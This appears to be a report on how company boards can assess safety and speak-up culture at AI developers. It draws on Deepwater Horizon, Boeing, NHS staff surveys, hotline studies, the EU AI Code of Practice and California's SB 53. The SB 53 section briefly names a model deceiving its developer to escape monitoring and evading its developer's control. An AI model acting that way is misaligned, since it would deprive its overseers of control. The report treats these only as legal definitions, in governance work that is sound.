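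In April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded while working for BP on the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. Insurance Journal reported that a U.S. Chemical Safety Board investigator saw an "eerie resemblance" to Texas City because BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, had again concentrated on injury rates. The board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) found that BP had developed a robust system for managing risk after Texas City, but that the Macondo well did not benefit from it. Individual BP employees' performance plans did not include measures of process safety.

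Nobody knows whether an expert with a wider remit would have prevented the explosion. But a board that commissions an assessment after an accident will naturally focus it on the part of the company where the accident happened, and the next accident may happen elsewhere. If an AI developer's chatbot caused a scandal, directors would learn little from a review of the chatbot team about the team building agents that write the company's own code. Before accepting such a review, directors could list the company's most dangerous activities and check which ones the review leaves out.

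### What workers said on the Deepwater Horizon

After a series of serious accidents and near misses, Transocean commissioned the risk management firm Lloyd's Register to study its safety culture. The investigators visited four rigs in March 2010, as well as Transocean's Houston offices. Two investigators were on the Deepwater Horizon from 12 to 16 March, where they held focus groups and interviews with at least 40 workers, according to the law firm Parker Waichman's summary of New York Times reporting.

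About 54% of the Deepwater Horizon's workers said they feared reprisals for reporting problems, compared with 43% across all four rigs, according to Energy Voice, which also drew on the New York Times. Nearly 40% of those interviewed on the four rigs said that the company usually investigated past problems only to find someone to blame. Workers also said that drilling took priority over planned maintenance. One told investigators, in a quote reprinted by the Society of Environmental Journalists, "At nine years old, Deepwater Horizon has never been in dry dock."

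Some answers were much better. A passage quoted in Eblin Group's *Fear Kills* shows that almost everyone felt able to raise safety concerns and thought that something would be done about them if the matter was within the rig's control. These answers are compatible with the fear of reprisals because the questions cover different situations. Someone can point out a loose railing fairly safely, but could lose their job for reporting their own mistake or a fault that would stop drilling. A survey that asked only whether people felt able to raise concerns would have made the rig's safety culture look healthy.

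A summary of the report that Transocean released described safety management on the rig as relatively strong and said workers viewed the rig's managers very positively. Directors who read only that summary would not have learned how many of the crew were afraid.

The report was confidential and became public when the New York Times obtained it in July 2010, three months after the explosion on 20 April. Neither the newspaper accounts nor Lloyd's Register's statement about its work identifies who at Transocean had seen the findings before the explosion. The investigators had left the rig only 35 days earlier and had four rigs to report on. A survey that takes months to reach the board is of little use against a danger weeks away, so directors could ask the assessors to phone them immediately about anything urgent and send the full analysis later.

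Transocean had other evidence that its staff feared blame. When Britain's Health and Safety Executive inspected four of its North Sea rigs in 2009, inspectors praised the company's training and communication but found a culture of "discipline, blame and zero tolerance", according to SHP's *Blame culture prominent on Transocean rigs*. In December 2009, oil and gas flowed up a well onto another of its North Sea rigs, and a blowout preventer averted disaster. Lessons from that incident could have helped at Macondo, according to the Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012).

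After the explosion, the US Coast Guard criticised Transocean's "poor safety culture", according to *US Coast Guard slams Transocean* (2011). It found that poor maintenance, inadequate training and bypassed alarms had kept the crew from shutting down the well. The maintenance finding agrees with what workers had said in March, whereas on Snorre A the investigators contradicted the survey. Two likely reasons for the difference are that the Lloyd's Register team spent days on the rig talking to people, and that Transocean had sent the team because things were already going wrong.

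Even so, the results did not identify the Deepwater Horizon as the rig that would explode. If the four rigs had equal numbers of respondents, about 39% of workers on the other three also feared reprisals, and those rigs did not explode. Fear that widespread is a reason to act wherever it appears, but a board can't use it to predict where or when an accident will happen.

### What missing answers and averages hide

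Directors usually see a survey result as a single percentage, which can differ widely from the share among all employees if many didn't reply. Suppose an AI developer asks its 1,000 employees whether a failed safety test would delay a launch, and 700 reply. If 85% of those who reply say yes, that is 595 people. The share among all employees could be anywhere from 59.5%, if none of the other 300 would have said yes, to 89.5%, if all of them would have.

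In general, if *r* is the share of staff who reply and *p* is the share of replies that are favourable, the true share lies between *rp* and *rp* + (1 – *r*). The gap between the two limits is always the share who did not reply, in this case 30 percentage points. Here are the limits for a favourable score of 85% at other response rates:

| Response rate | Lowest possible true share | Highest possible true share |
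|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25.5% | 95.5% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 92.5% |
| 70% | 59.5% | 89.5% |
| 90% | 76.5% | 86.5% |

Britain's nuclear regulator accepts response rates as low as roughly 30%. At that rate, a survey can score 85% even if almost three-quarters of all staff disagree. In the Dutch squadron, only 31 of the 76 staff replied. Of those, 87% gave a favourable answer to an item about whether staff felt empowered to act on safety, so the share among all staff could have been anywhere from 36% to 95%.

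The extremes are unlikely, since people also fail to reply because they are busy or on holiday. But frightened or disillusioned employees have more reason not to reply, so the true favourable share is probably somewhat below the reported score. The board can also calculate how unfavourable the non-respondents would have to be to change its view. If 70% of employees reply and 85% of those are favourable, the share among all employees would fall below 70% only if fewer than 35% of non-respondents were favourable. An assessor could interview 20 or 30 non-respondents, chosen at random, to see whether that is plausible.

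Missing answers can also create a false trend. Suppose 800 people reply one year and 640 of them answer favourably, which is 80%. The next year, 50 of the unhappy ones don't reply. The 640 favourable answers are now out of 750, so the score rises to 85% although nobody has changed their mind.

Averages can hide a problem even when everyone replies. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, 60 of whom work in the safety team. Of the other 4,940, 92% give a favourable answer. In the safety team, only 40% do. The company's average is

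(4,940 × 92% + 60 × 40%) ÷ 5,000 = 91.4%

The safety team knows most about the dangers, but its answers have lowered the average score by 0.6 percentage points, which most directors would ignore. Because the team makes up only 1.2% of the workforce, the average would still be 90.9% if every member answered unfavourably.

### How a board should commission a survey

The board should therefore ask for results by team and by job level. It should at least see separate results and response rates for the safety team, the people who build the models, the people who launch them and the senior managers. Job level matters because executives tend to be more positive than the staff below them, as APRA's surveys of Australian banks found.

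An analyst can divide the results only so finely. In a team of five, managers may be able to guess who gave the bad answers, and one person's mood can shift the score by 20 points. Strauch cites a related criticism by the safety researcher Frank Guldenmund, that groups with a common culture are often too small for random influences to average out. A company could withhold scores for groups with fewer than, say, ten replies and have an outsider interview those people instead. It should not merge a small safety team into a large engineering department to protect anonymity, because the department's average could hide the safety team's answers.

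The main survey questions should stay the same each year. Otherwise managers can replace a question that produced an embarrassing answer, and the board won't know whether a score rose because the company improved or because the wording became easier. A few questions can change each year to cover new risks, as long as the board compares only the unchanged ones. The survey should also ask about events as well as opinions, because staff learn which answers please their managers. A loyal employee would find it harder to give a falsely favorable answer to "In the past year, did you see a launch go ahead before someone had resolved a failed test?" than to "Does the company put safety first?"

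Staff also need to be able to answer in their own words. A fixed question about maintenance on the Deepwater Horizon would have produced a percentage, but the remark about the dry dock gave directors something they could check with one phone call. Free-text answers don't solve Antonsen's problem, because people can't write about dangers they no longer notice. Wording can also identify a writer, so the analyst should paraphrase comments from small teams before anyone else reads them.

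Finally, the analyst should report to the part-time directors, not to management. The directors should choose the analyst, approve the questions, and receive the full results no later than the chief executive does. An analyst whose next contract depends on the head of human resources has a reason to describe a frightened crew as a relatively strong one. Managers will still need the results, since they have to fix most of the problems, and they may have good explanations for some of the scores. The directors can better judge those explanations if they have already read the answers.

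## Speak-up data: Boeing, company hotlines and the English health service

Speak-up data, a company's records of employees' concerns, shows what happened when employees reported problems, whereas surveys show only what employees expect would happen. But a board usually gets a page of totals, which can look the same whether employees feel safe raising concerns or are afraid to.

### Five figures with two explanations each

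Suppose an AI developer with 1,000 employees gives its directors these figures for the past year:

| Figure | Reassuring explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 15 reports | Little went wrong | Staff were afraid to report, did not know how, or thought it pointless |
| 40% anonymous | Staff used a protection that the company offers | Staff did not trust the company with their names |
| One-third upheld | Many reports rested on a misunderstanding | Investigators tended to believe managers |
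| 29 days to close a case, on average | Investigators worked quickly | Investigators closed hard cases without solving the problem |
| No retaliation claims | Nobody suffered for reporting | People who suffered left, or did not dare to complain again |

The average time to close a case can hide a long delay in a serious one. If investigators closed 14 complaints about expenses in 10 days each but took 300 days over one about a skipped safety test, the average would be (14 × 10 + 300) ÷ 15, or about 29 days. A director who asked how long the most serious case took would find the delay.

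The number of reports is the most ambiguous figure. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* points out that a high number may mean a lot of misconduct, and a low one may mean that employees think reporting is futile. Some executives ignore the second possibility. According to NAVEX Global (2018), a company that runs hotlines, compliance officers told Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, two American business professors, that many leadership teams had a goal of zero reports. The professors noted that a company can easily achieve this by not telling employees about the hotline, or by making them uncomfortable about using it.

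### Do more reports mean more trouble?

Stubben and Welch tested this with NAVEX's records from more than 900 public companies. They did not see names or the text of any report, but they could measure how actively employees used each company's system. They then compared this with the lawsuits the company faced and what it paid to settle them. They published the study in 2020, and gave these results in an earlier summary, the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018):

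| Difference associated with one standard deviation more use | Following year | Following three years |
|---|---|---|
| Number of lawsuits | 3.9% lower | 6.9% lower |
| Total settlements | 8.9% lower | 20.4% lower |

If use followed a bell curve, a company one standard deviation above the average would use its system more than about 84% of companies do. If an average company faced 30 lawsuits over three years, this one would face about 28.

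The direction of the result matters more than its size. Companies with busy hotlines faced fewer lawsuits, when they should have faced more if a busy hotline simply meant more wrongdoing. Stubben and Welch also found no sign that more employees at these companies went to regulators. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, cites the published study as finding a similar link between hotline use and government fines.

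None of this proves that reports prevent lawsuits, since good management may lead to both more reports and fewer lawsuits. The study found that companies with more active systems tended to be more profitable, and that companies with weaker governance were less likely to use theirs actively. Most of the reports probably had little to do with dangerous products, since the systems also handle harassment, theft and accounting complaints. Lawsuits are also a poor measure of AI safety, because a model could help with cyberattacks for a long time before anyone sued.

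So directors have no reason to be alarmed by a rise in reports, but they should ask what caused a fall. The differences are too small to judge a single company by its count. In Financial Advisor's *Whistleblowing Can Signal That Your Firm Is Doing Something Right*, Welch said that boards should demand this data and read it alongside other measures of the business.

### Testing the hotline

A board can also test its hotline by using it. In *The Difficulty of Being Good*, Soltes (2018) tested hotlines at nearly 250 companies, drawn at random from 685 large and mid-sized American ones. He sent each company four messages, about manipulated accounts, bribery, harassment and discrimination. Each described something that might be about to go wrong and asked what to do. Compliance officers told him his first drafts were too well written to be convincing, so he made them more casual. He sent the messages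 in random order over two months and checked for a reply after two weeks.

Soltes met at least one obstacle at 20% of the companies, such as a disconnected phone line, an email that bounced or a link to the wrong website. In a pilot call to one company, the line went dead after 11 minutes and, on a second attempt, after 13. Both times, the person taking the report was looking for the PIN that callers need to follow up. He could not tell whether this was a coincidence.

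More than 90% of the companies replied in good time, however, and Soltes concluded that critics exaggerate how often companies ignore reports. But companies he had predicted would have weak financial controls tended to answer the bribery question by saying that the employee could go ahead, without asking for more information. Thirteen percent of companies discouraged anonymous reports in their codes of conduct, and those with likely control weaknesses or recent penalties were more likely to do so.

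The study, published in a journal as *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), probably makes companies in general look better than they are, because it tested large firms, which are more likely to have a proper compliance department. Soltes also did not answer the companies' follow-up questions, so he learned whether they replied but not whether they would have investigated properly or protected the employee.

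An AI developer's board could repeat the test in an afternoon. The audit committee chair would ask an outsider to send a message through each channel, including those open to contractors, and see who replied. One message should be about a failed safety test. More than 90% of the companies that Soltes studied paid an outside firm to run their hotline, and an operator who mostly hears about harassment and expenses might not realise that such a message is urgent.

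### What English health workers expect

Hotline records leave out everybody who kept quiet. To learn about those people, an employer has to ask staff whether they would speak up and what they think would happen next. The National Health Service (NHS) in England asks both questions every year, in the same words. NHS England's *2025 NHS Staff Survey* (2026) reports the answers of about 751,000 people at 206 trusts, the organisations that run its hospitals, ambulances and community services:

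| Share of staff who agree | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I feel safe to speak up about anything that concerns me | 62.1% | 61.5% | 62.4% | 61.8% | 60.3% |
| My organisation would address my concern | 49.8% | 48.7% | 50.1% | 49.5% | 47.6% |
| I would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice | 75.2% | 72.1% | 71.5% | 71.6% | 71.1% |
| My organisation would address that clinical concern | 59.5% | 56.8% | 56.9% | 56.8% | 55.5% |

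All four figures were at a five-year low in 2025. With so many replies, the falls are not due to chance. But only 49% of staff answered, and a change in who answers could also affect the scores. The Nuffield Trust's *Generational divides stark as NHS Staff Survey shows worrying signs* (2026) highlighted the loss of confidence that organisations act on concerns.

The first two rows are the most useful to compare. In 2025, 60.3% of staff felt safe to speak up, but only 47.6% expected their organisation to act. So at least one in five of those who felt safe did not expect it to act, which is what staff at Commonwealth Bank described. Similarly, 86% said their organisation encouraged staff to report errors and near misses, but only 67% said it took action to prevent a repeat, and 61% said it told staff what had changed.

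Employers can encourage reporting with a campaign of a few weeks, but dealing with the reports takes much longer. *Speaking up in healthcare* (2025), from the National Guardian's Office, the body that promotes speaking up in the NHS, called for clear follow-through on concerns and for consequences when no one acts.

The national average also hides opposite trends. At ambulance trusts, the share of staff who felt safe to speak up rose from 51% in 2021 to 54% in 2025, while at general hospital trusts it fell from 61% to 59%. At community trusts it was 70%. An AI developer could copy the paired questions word for word and compare its safety team's answers with those from the rest of the company. The answers would still only measure expectations, and some staff may be pessimistic only because nobody told them that the organisation had fixed a problem.

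### Boeing's safety committee and Speak Up

Although Boeing had a board safety committee, a confidential reporting system and a written safety policy, part of a Boeing aircraft came off in flight in January 2024. The company had set up most of these measures after two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. In 2019, the board created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee to oversee the safety of Boeing's products and added safety experience to its criteria for choosing directors. The same year, the company launched Speak Up, an internal website where employees can report concerns confidentially.

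Congress ordered an outside review in 2020. The expert panel that carried it out started work in March 2023 and reported in February 2024, in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (the FAA, or Federal Aviation Administration, regulates American aviation). The panel drew on:

- more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents
- seven surveys, by Boeing and two trade unions
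- more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each, with people from Boeing and the FAA

The Boeing interviewees worked at all levels, from the production line to the top of the company, and included one board member. However, some said that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. Confidentiality agreements also kept Boeing's documents out of the report. The panel usually wrote that "many" or "some" employees held a view, so readers cannot tell how common it was.

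The panel's main finding was a "disconnect" on safety culture between senior managers and everyone else. Boeing's procedures followed international standards, but many employees did not know about the company's safety culture programme or understand their part in it. Koenig (2024) reported for the Associated Press that employees who check the company's aircraft questioned whether they could raise problems without retaliation.

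### Concerns that Speak Up did not capture

Employees told the panel that they did not trust Speak Up to keep them anonymous, and most preferred to tell their manager. The panel could not tell whether managers recorded these concerns or dealt with them systematically. A director who followed the Speak Up totals would therefore have missed most of the concerns staff raised.

A manager who decided on pay and promotions might also have to investigate a report from their own part of the company. Employees who used the system did not always hear the outcome. Boeing had a slogan, "Seek, Speak & Listen", but the panel saw little or no attention to seeking and listening.

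The panel looked closely at more than 1,000 Boeing employees who approve designs and inspect aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Their position resembles that of an AI developer's safety evaluators, because the company pays them and they may have to tell it something it doesn't want to hear. Boeing had reorganised their management to protect them. The panel thought this had helped but said managers could still retaliate through pay or by ranking people for temporary layoffs. Some employees said their bosses treated them differently after they raised concerns, or gave them new assignments they had not asked for. Few people would file a formal retaliation claim over a change of assignment, so a board that counts only claims would probably never hear of it.

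### The door plug and the jump in reports

In January 2024, as the panel was finishing its work, a door plug (a cover that fills an unused exit) came off a Boeing 737-9 during an Alaska Airlines flight. The bolts that should have held it in place were missing, according to Radical Compliance's *Boeing's Report on Speakup Culture*. In Boeing's *2024 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report*, Michael Delaney, then the company's safety chief, called the accident a "stark reminder" of the link between safety and the quality of the work.

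The accident does not prove that the safety committee or Speak Up had failed. Perhaps nobody noticed the missing bolts, somebody noticed and said nothing, or somebody told a manager who did nothing. Each would need a different remedy. Congress had not asked the panel to investigate individual accidents, so its report does not settle the question.

Speak Up reports then more than tripled, rising 220% from 2023 to 2024 according to Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025). The chief project engineer for the 737 said this showed that people felt more comfortable raising issues. AirInsight's *The Daily Boeing* (2024) had already asked whether an earlier rise reflected a better culture or a rush of concerns after the accident. During 2024 Boeing also trained nearly 160,000 employees to report hazards, paused production to discuss safety and made Speak Up easier to use, all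 of which could have increased the number of reports.

Employees may also have taken concerns to Speak Up that they would previously have taken to their manager. Suppose staff raise 100 concerns in one year, 10 of them through Speak Up and 90 with managers, and another 100 the next year, 32 of them through Speak Up. Speak Up reports would rise by 220% with no increase in total concerns. Such a shift would still be useful, because the company can track logged concerns, but it would not mean that more people were speaking up.

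Boeing has better evidence from a survey of the employees who act for the FAA. Boeing commissions the survey under the FAA's oversight, and an outside company asks these employees each year whether they have experienced interference in that work. The share who said yes fell from 13.9% in 2022 to 12.1% in 2023 and 8.9% in 2024. Unlike the Speak Up total, this figure has a known denominator. More than 900 employees received the 2024 survey and 67% replied, so roughly 50 people reported interference. The trend is encouraging, but Boeing's directors could still ask what happened to those 50 people.

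### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations and said the regulator was tracking each one. By its 2025 report, Boeing had completed or made substantial progress on its response. It no longer assigns a Speak Up report to the direct manager of the person who made it. Employees can follow their own reports on a private page and see figures on the number and outcomes of all reports. Employees acting for the FAA can consult an ombudsperson, who reports twice a year to the board's safety committee. This arrangement may be the most valuable for directors, because it gives them a source of information outside those employees' management line.

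In January 2025, Boeing's internal auditors also began inspecting aircraft work without warning. Boeing's *2026 Global Sustainability Report* (2026), published in July, says they completed 475 of these audits at five sites during 2025. It says the safety committee hears about the performance of the company's safety management system at every meeting.

In a November 2025 survey, 76% of Boeing employees said they felt engaged, up 8 percentage points from February. Boeing's *Culture change continues to gain momentum* (2026) reports that 79% are proud to work there, up 12 points, though Boeing's *Employee pride rebounds with more work to do* (2026) says that parts of the culture still need work. However, pride and engagement are measures of climate. An employee can be proud of the company and still doubt that it would act on a concern, so the NHS questions would be more useful to the safety committee.

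The number of Speak Up reports could also rise simply because Boeing has more staff. Boeing bought Spirit AeroSystems, a large supplier, in 2025, and Spirit's employees may start to use Speak Up. The board should therefore ask for the number of reports per 1,000 employees.

### How to trace one concern

Tracing means following a single concern from the moment somebody raised it until at least a year later. An assessor from outside the management line starts with the original message, because a later summary may have softened it. They then work forward, checking documents against what each person involved remembers. In the invented case of the 1 June launch, the result might look like this:

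| Question | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| When did someone raise it, and with whom? | The first message | The evaluator wrote to the head of safety on 20 May |
| Who decided what to do? | Minutes, emails and separate interviews | On 27 May the launch manager decided that a filter would be enough |
| What changed? | The fix, and a new test of it | Engineers added the filter on 31 May, but nobody repeated the test until July, when the model failed again |
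| Did the company reply? | The reply, and the evaluator's account | The evaluator learned of the decision from the launch announcement |
| What happened to the person a year later? | Pay, ratings, assignments and an interview | The evaluator had moved to a team that does not test models before launch |

The company's speak-up figures for that year would include none of this, because the evaluator told a manager and nobody logged it. Yet the directors would learn that a person responsible for the launch date could overrule a failed test, and that the company released the model without checking the fix. They could see both problems without understanding how the filter worked.

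The last row needs the most care because the evaluator may have asked for the move. The assessor should ask whether they did, and compare their pay and ratings with what they were before May and with those of colleagues who raised no concerns. One case will rarely prove retaliation, but three evaluators who all changed teams within a year of objecting would justify a closer look. If someone has left the company, the assessor should try to interview them too.

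Somebody has to put the follow-up in the board's calendar, because the compliance department will normally have closed the case months before. The assessor needs the person's consent to look at personnel records, and must not try to identify anyone who reported anonymously. For anonymous reports, the assessor can still check what the company decided and changed, and send questions through the hotline if it allows replies.

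### Which cases to choose, and how many

The assessor should choose the cases, because managers would tend to pick ones that ended well. The assessor can draw some at random from the speak-up records. Boeing's experience suggests also looking outside those records, so the assessor should ask staff about concerns they raised only with a manager.

A third way is to work backwards from something that went wrong. Soltes quotes an audit manager at ADT, an American security company whose hotline received more than 100 allegations of fraud a year. While investigating one theft scheme, the auditors found more than seven calls about it from the previous two years, none of which had been properly investigated. The scheme cost the company more than $100,000, and the manager thought that acting on the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000. Tracing this one case revealed that the company was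 not following up on reports, even though the number of allegations made the hotline look busy and trusted.

A few cases cannot show how common a fault is, but they have a good chance of exposing one that is widespread. If a company mishandles a share *q* of its concerns and the assessor traces *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one mishandled case is 1 – (1 – *q*)ⁿ:

| Share of concerns mishandled | 5 cases traced | 10 cases traced | 20 cases traced |
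|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 30% | 83% | 97% | More than 99% |

These figures assume that the assessor will recognise a mishandled case. Five well-handled cases are only weak reassurance, because a company that mishandles 30% of its concerns would still pass such a check about one time in six. One badly handled case is more informative, because it shows directors where the concern stalled and who could have moved it forward.

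Serious concerns are also rarer than complaints about expenses, so a random sample may miss them. The assessor should trace every report about a dangerous capability or a skipped test, and sample the rest. At a developer with 15 reports a year, one person could trace them all and still have time to look for concerns that never reached the hotline.

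## What EU and California rules ask of AI developers on culture

The European Union's 2025 code for general-purpose AI models describes a healthy risk culture and lists signs of one, but signing the code is voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), also from 2025, requires the largest developers to give some employees an anonymous way to report dangers, and to share those reports with directors at least once a quarter. It does not require developers to promote or measure culture.

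### The EU's seven signs of a healthy risk culture

The EU's AI Act sets legal duties for companies that offer general-purpose AI models, and stricter duties for models advanced enough to pose what it calls systemic risk. Independent experts wrote the *Code of Practice* (2025) to help companies meet these duties. Its Safety and Security chapter covers only the most advanced models.

Under Measure 8.3 of that chapter, signatories promise to promote a healthy risk culture and to take steps so that the people responsible for managing systemic risk take a "reasoned and balanced approach" to it. Those people include directors, because Measure 8.1 gives the board, or another suitable independent body, a share of the responsibility.

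The measure offers seven examples of indicators. The right-hand column suggests what a board could ask to see for each.

| Indicator, in short | Evidence a board could request |
|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the safety framework to staff | A year of the chief executive's messages to staff |
| Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about risk | Minutes of a disputed launch decision, and interviews about it |
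| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking and biased assessments | Evaluators' bonus terms and reporting lines |
| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels and understand the framework | Scores and response rates for each team |
| Staff actively use internal channels, and the company acts appropriately on reports | Several concerns traced from start to finish |
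| The company tells workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year and keeps it easy to find | The latest notice, and a check that contractors received it |
| The company does not retaliate against people who take well-founded information about systemic risks to the authorities | Those people's pay, ratings and assignments a year later |

These are examples linked by "and/or", so a company does not have to show all seven.

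The fourth indicator depends on what a company's survey finds, so running one is not enough to meet it. But the Code sets no minimum score or response rate and does not require results by team, so a good company-wide average could hide poor results from the safety team.

The fifth indicator is better designed because it combines use of the channels, which is ambiguous by itself, with action on the reports. The sixth is the easiest to meet and the least informative, since one email a year would probably satisfy it.

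The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) counts negative evaluations and hostile work environments as retaliation, as well as dismissal, so it would cover the quieter forms of punishment that some Boeing employees described. It is narrower about who is protected. The evaluator in the invented case of the 1 June launch falls outside its protection because they wrote to the head of safety, not to a regulator. The EU's separate whistleblower directive still applies, because the Code leaves it intact.

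Commitment 4 of the Code covers what a company does when a model fails a test. Under it, companies decide whether to develop, release or use a model based on whether its risks are acceptable. None of the seven indicators directly covers this decision. A board should read the indicators alongside Commitment 4, because a company whose staff are comfortable raising concerns could still release a model that failed a test.

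### Structure and computing power

Two neighbouring measures are easier to check than culture. Measure 8.1 describes a structure that companies can adopt to be presumed compliant. A board committee or similar independent body oversees systemic risk, and the executives who run research and products manage it. An executive who runs neither monitors how well they do so. Someone such as the head of internal audit assures the board that the whole arrangement is adequate.

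In the invented case, the launch manager decided that a filter was enough to address the failed test. Under the Code's structure, an executive with no stake in the launch would have been responsible for monitoring how the company handled that risk. A director can check an organisation chart to see whether the company has such an executive. Measure 8.3 has no equivalent presumption, so no chart or policy can establish that a company's culture is healthy.

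Measure 8.2 requires boards and senior executives to oversee whether the people managing risk have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power may be the most revealing of these at an AI developer, because safety tests and product work compete for the same chips. If the annual plan gives the safety team 10% of the chips and usage records show that it received 4%, directors can see the shortfall without technical knowledge. They would still need to ask why, since the team may have needed less than it expected.

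### Who has signed, and how the EU enforces the rules

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties are binding. Companies that sign the Code can follow it to show that they comply with the Act, which the Commission says reduces their paperwork and gives them more legal certainty. Companies that do not sign must show compliance another way. The Code states, however, that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

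The Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025, but the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. From that date, the Commission could demand information, seek access to models or have them recalled. Its AI Office, which supervises these companies, can also ask signatories for records of their main decisions about systemic risk. These records might well show how a company handled a failed test, but it is less clear whether they would include a staff survey.

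The Code does not require companies to publish survey results. Where necessary for managing risk, they publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, so outsiders may never learn what staff said. The Commission would also find it hard to act against a company for poor culture alone. The meanings of "healthy" and "appropriate" are open to dispute, and Steven Maijoor of the Dutch central bank has described how hard it is for a supervisor to connect judgements about behaviour to its legal powers. For now, Measure 8.3 is probably more useful to a board as a list of questions than to a regulator as a basis for penalties.

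### California's channel to the board

SB 53, which California's governor signed on 29 September 2025, depends less on judgement. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must provide the anonymous channel.

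Outsiders cannot always tell which companies are large frontier developers, because the law does not require developers to publish how much computing power they used. As of 26 January 2026, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to qualify, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

The California Legislature's *CA SB53* (2025) requires a channel for anonymous reports from covered employees. They can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities present a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

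The last duty refers to the disclosures and responses themselves, so a director has good grounds to refuse an update that gives only totals. The Institute for Law & AI considers the quarterly updates the channel's most important feature, but it is too optimistic in arguing that they give the board an accurate overview of employees' concerns. Most Boeing employees preferred to tell their manager about a problem, and a concern raised that way at an AI developer would not appear in the updates unless someone also entered it in the channel.

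Reports can also reach directors too late. If the evaluator in the invented case used the channel on 20 May, the first monthly update might arrive on 20 June and the directors might see the report on 30 June. The company would have met both deadlines, but the model would have been on sale since the beginning of June. A board can fix this by requiring that any report about a model awaiting release go to a named director within a day.

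The quarterly duty has one exception. If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share the disclosure with that person. The exception still allows the company to share it, so the board should prohibit this. The board should also decide who runs the channel, because the law requires only a "reasonable" process. The Institute warns that employees may be reluctant to report concerns if the channel is run by the company's own lawyers or by an executive who could be the subject of a complaint.

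Employees who report anonymously may still be identifiable in practice. If only the safety team can use the channel and only two of its members saw a test fail, managers can narrow a report of the failure to those two. The Institute points out that the law does not explicitly bar companies from trying to identify the person who reported. Opening the channel to all staff would make reporters harder to identify.

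### Who is covered, and for which dangers

SB 53 defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, model theft that leads to injury or loss, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The definition could be read broadly to include anyone who works on information security, or narrowly to cover only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophic risk. The Institute expects that a court may have to decide which reading applies.

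The definition excludes contractors, although AI developers often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour. Outside evaluation firms are not protected either. An older California law protects employees outside the definition if they report illegal conduct, including violations of SB 53, but it isn't clear that companies must let them use the anonymous channel.

The definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage, and it must happen in one of three ways:

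- a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a model carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- a model evades the control of its developer or user

In the hypothetical case, the model helps a person carry out a cyberattack. According to the Institute's analysis, an attack directed by a human does not count as a catastrophic risk, however large it is, so the evaluator could not report the test result as one. The evaluator might be able to report the company for breaking its safety framework, since SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. But there may be no breach to report until the company has launched the model.

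A board can go beyond these limits by opening the channel to every employee and contractor, for any safety concern, and asking for the same quarterly report on every concern raised.

The fine for retaliating against a whistleblower is small, at most $10,000, while a large developer that breaks its own framework or fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A lawsuit by the employee is the greater deterrent. Once the employee shows that reporting probably contributed to their treatment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated them the same way anyway. If it loses, it may also have to pay the employee's legal fees.

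Employees can misjudge how far SB 53 protects them. They can use the anonymous channel if they report in good faith, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause" to believe that the danger or violation is real. An employee who honestly reports a weak suspicion could therefore have no claim under the law if their identity leaks. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

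From 1 January 2027, California's attorney general must report every year on the disclosures from covered employees that the office has reviewed, without identifying anyone. The figures will be a new kind of public evidence, but they will leave out concerns that stayed inside the company. As with a quiet hotline, a low total could mean either that employees had few concerns or that they were reluctant to report them.

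### What the companies' own documents promise

The EU and California both rely on safety frameworks that developers write themselves. Under California's SB 53, a framework must describe the company's internal governance practices, and a company that breaks its framework can face a penalty. This gives companies a reason to make few commitments or to word them vaguely.

Stelling and colleagues measured how firm the promises in twelve frameworks were. One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more reviewed all the scores for consistency. A company received 0% on a criterion its framework did not mention, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for a partial treatment and 75% for substantial detail with minor gaps. Promises worded as "we may consider" scored lower than those worded as "we will".

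Three of the criteria concern culture: tone from the top, risk culture and speak-up culture. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for risk culture, which on this scale means that their frameworks mentioned it in passing or not at all.

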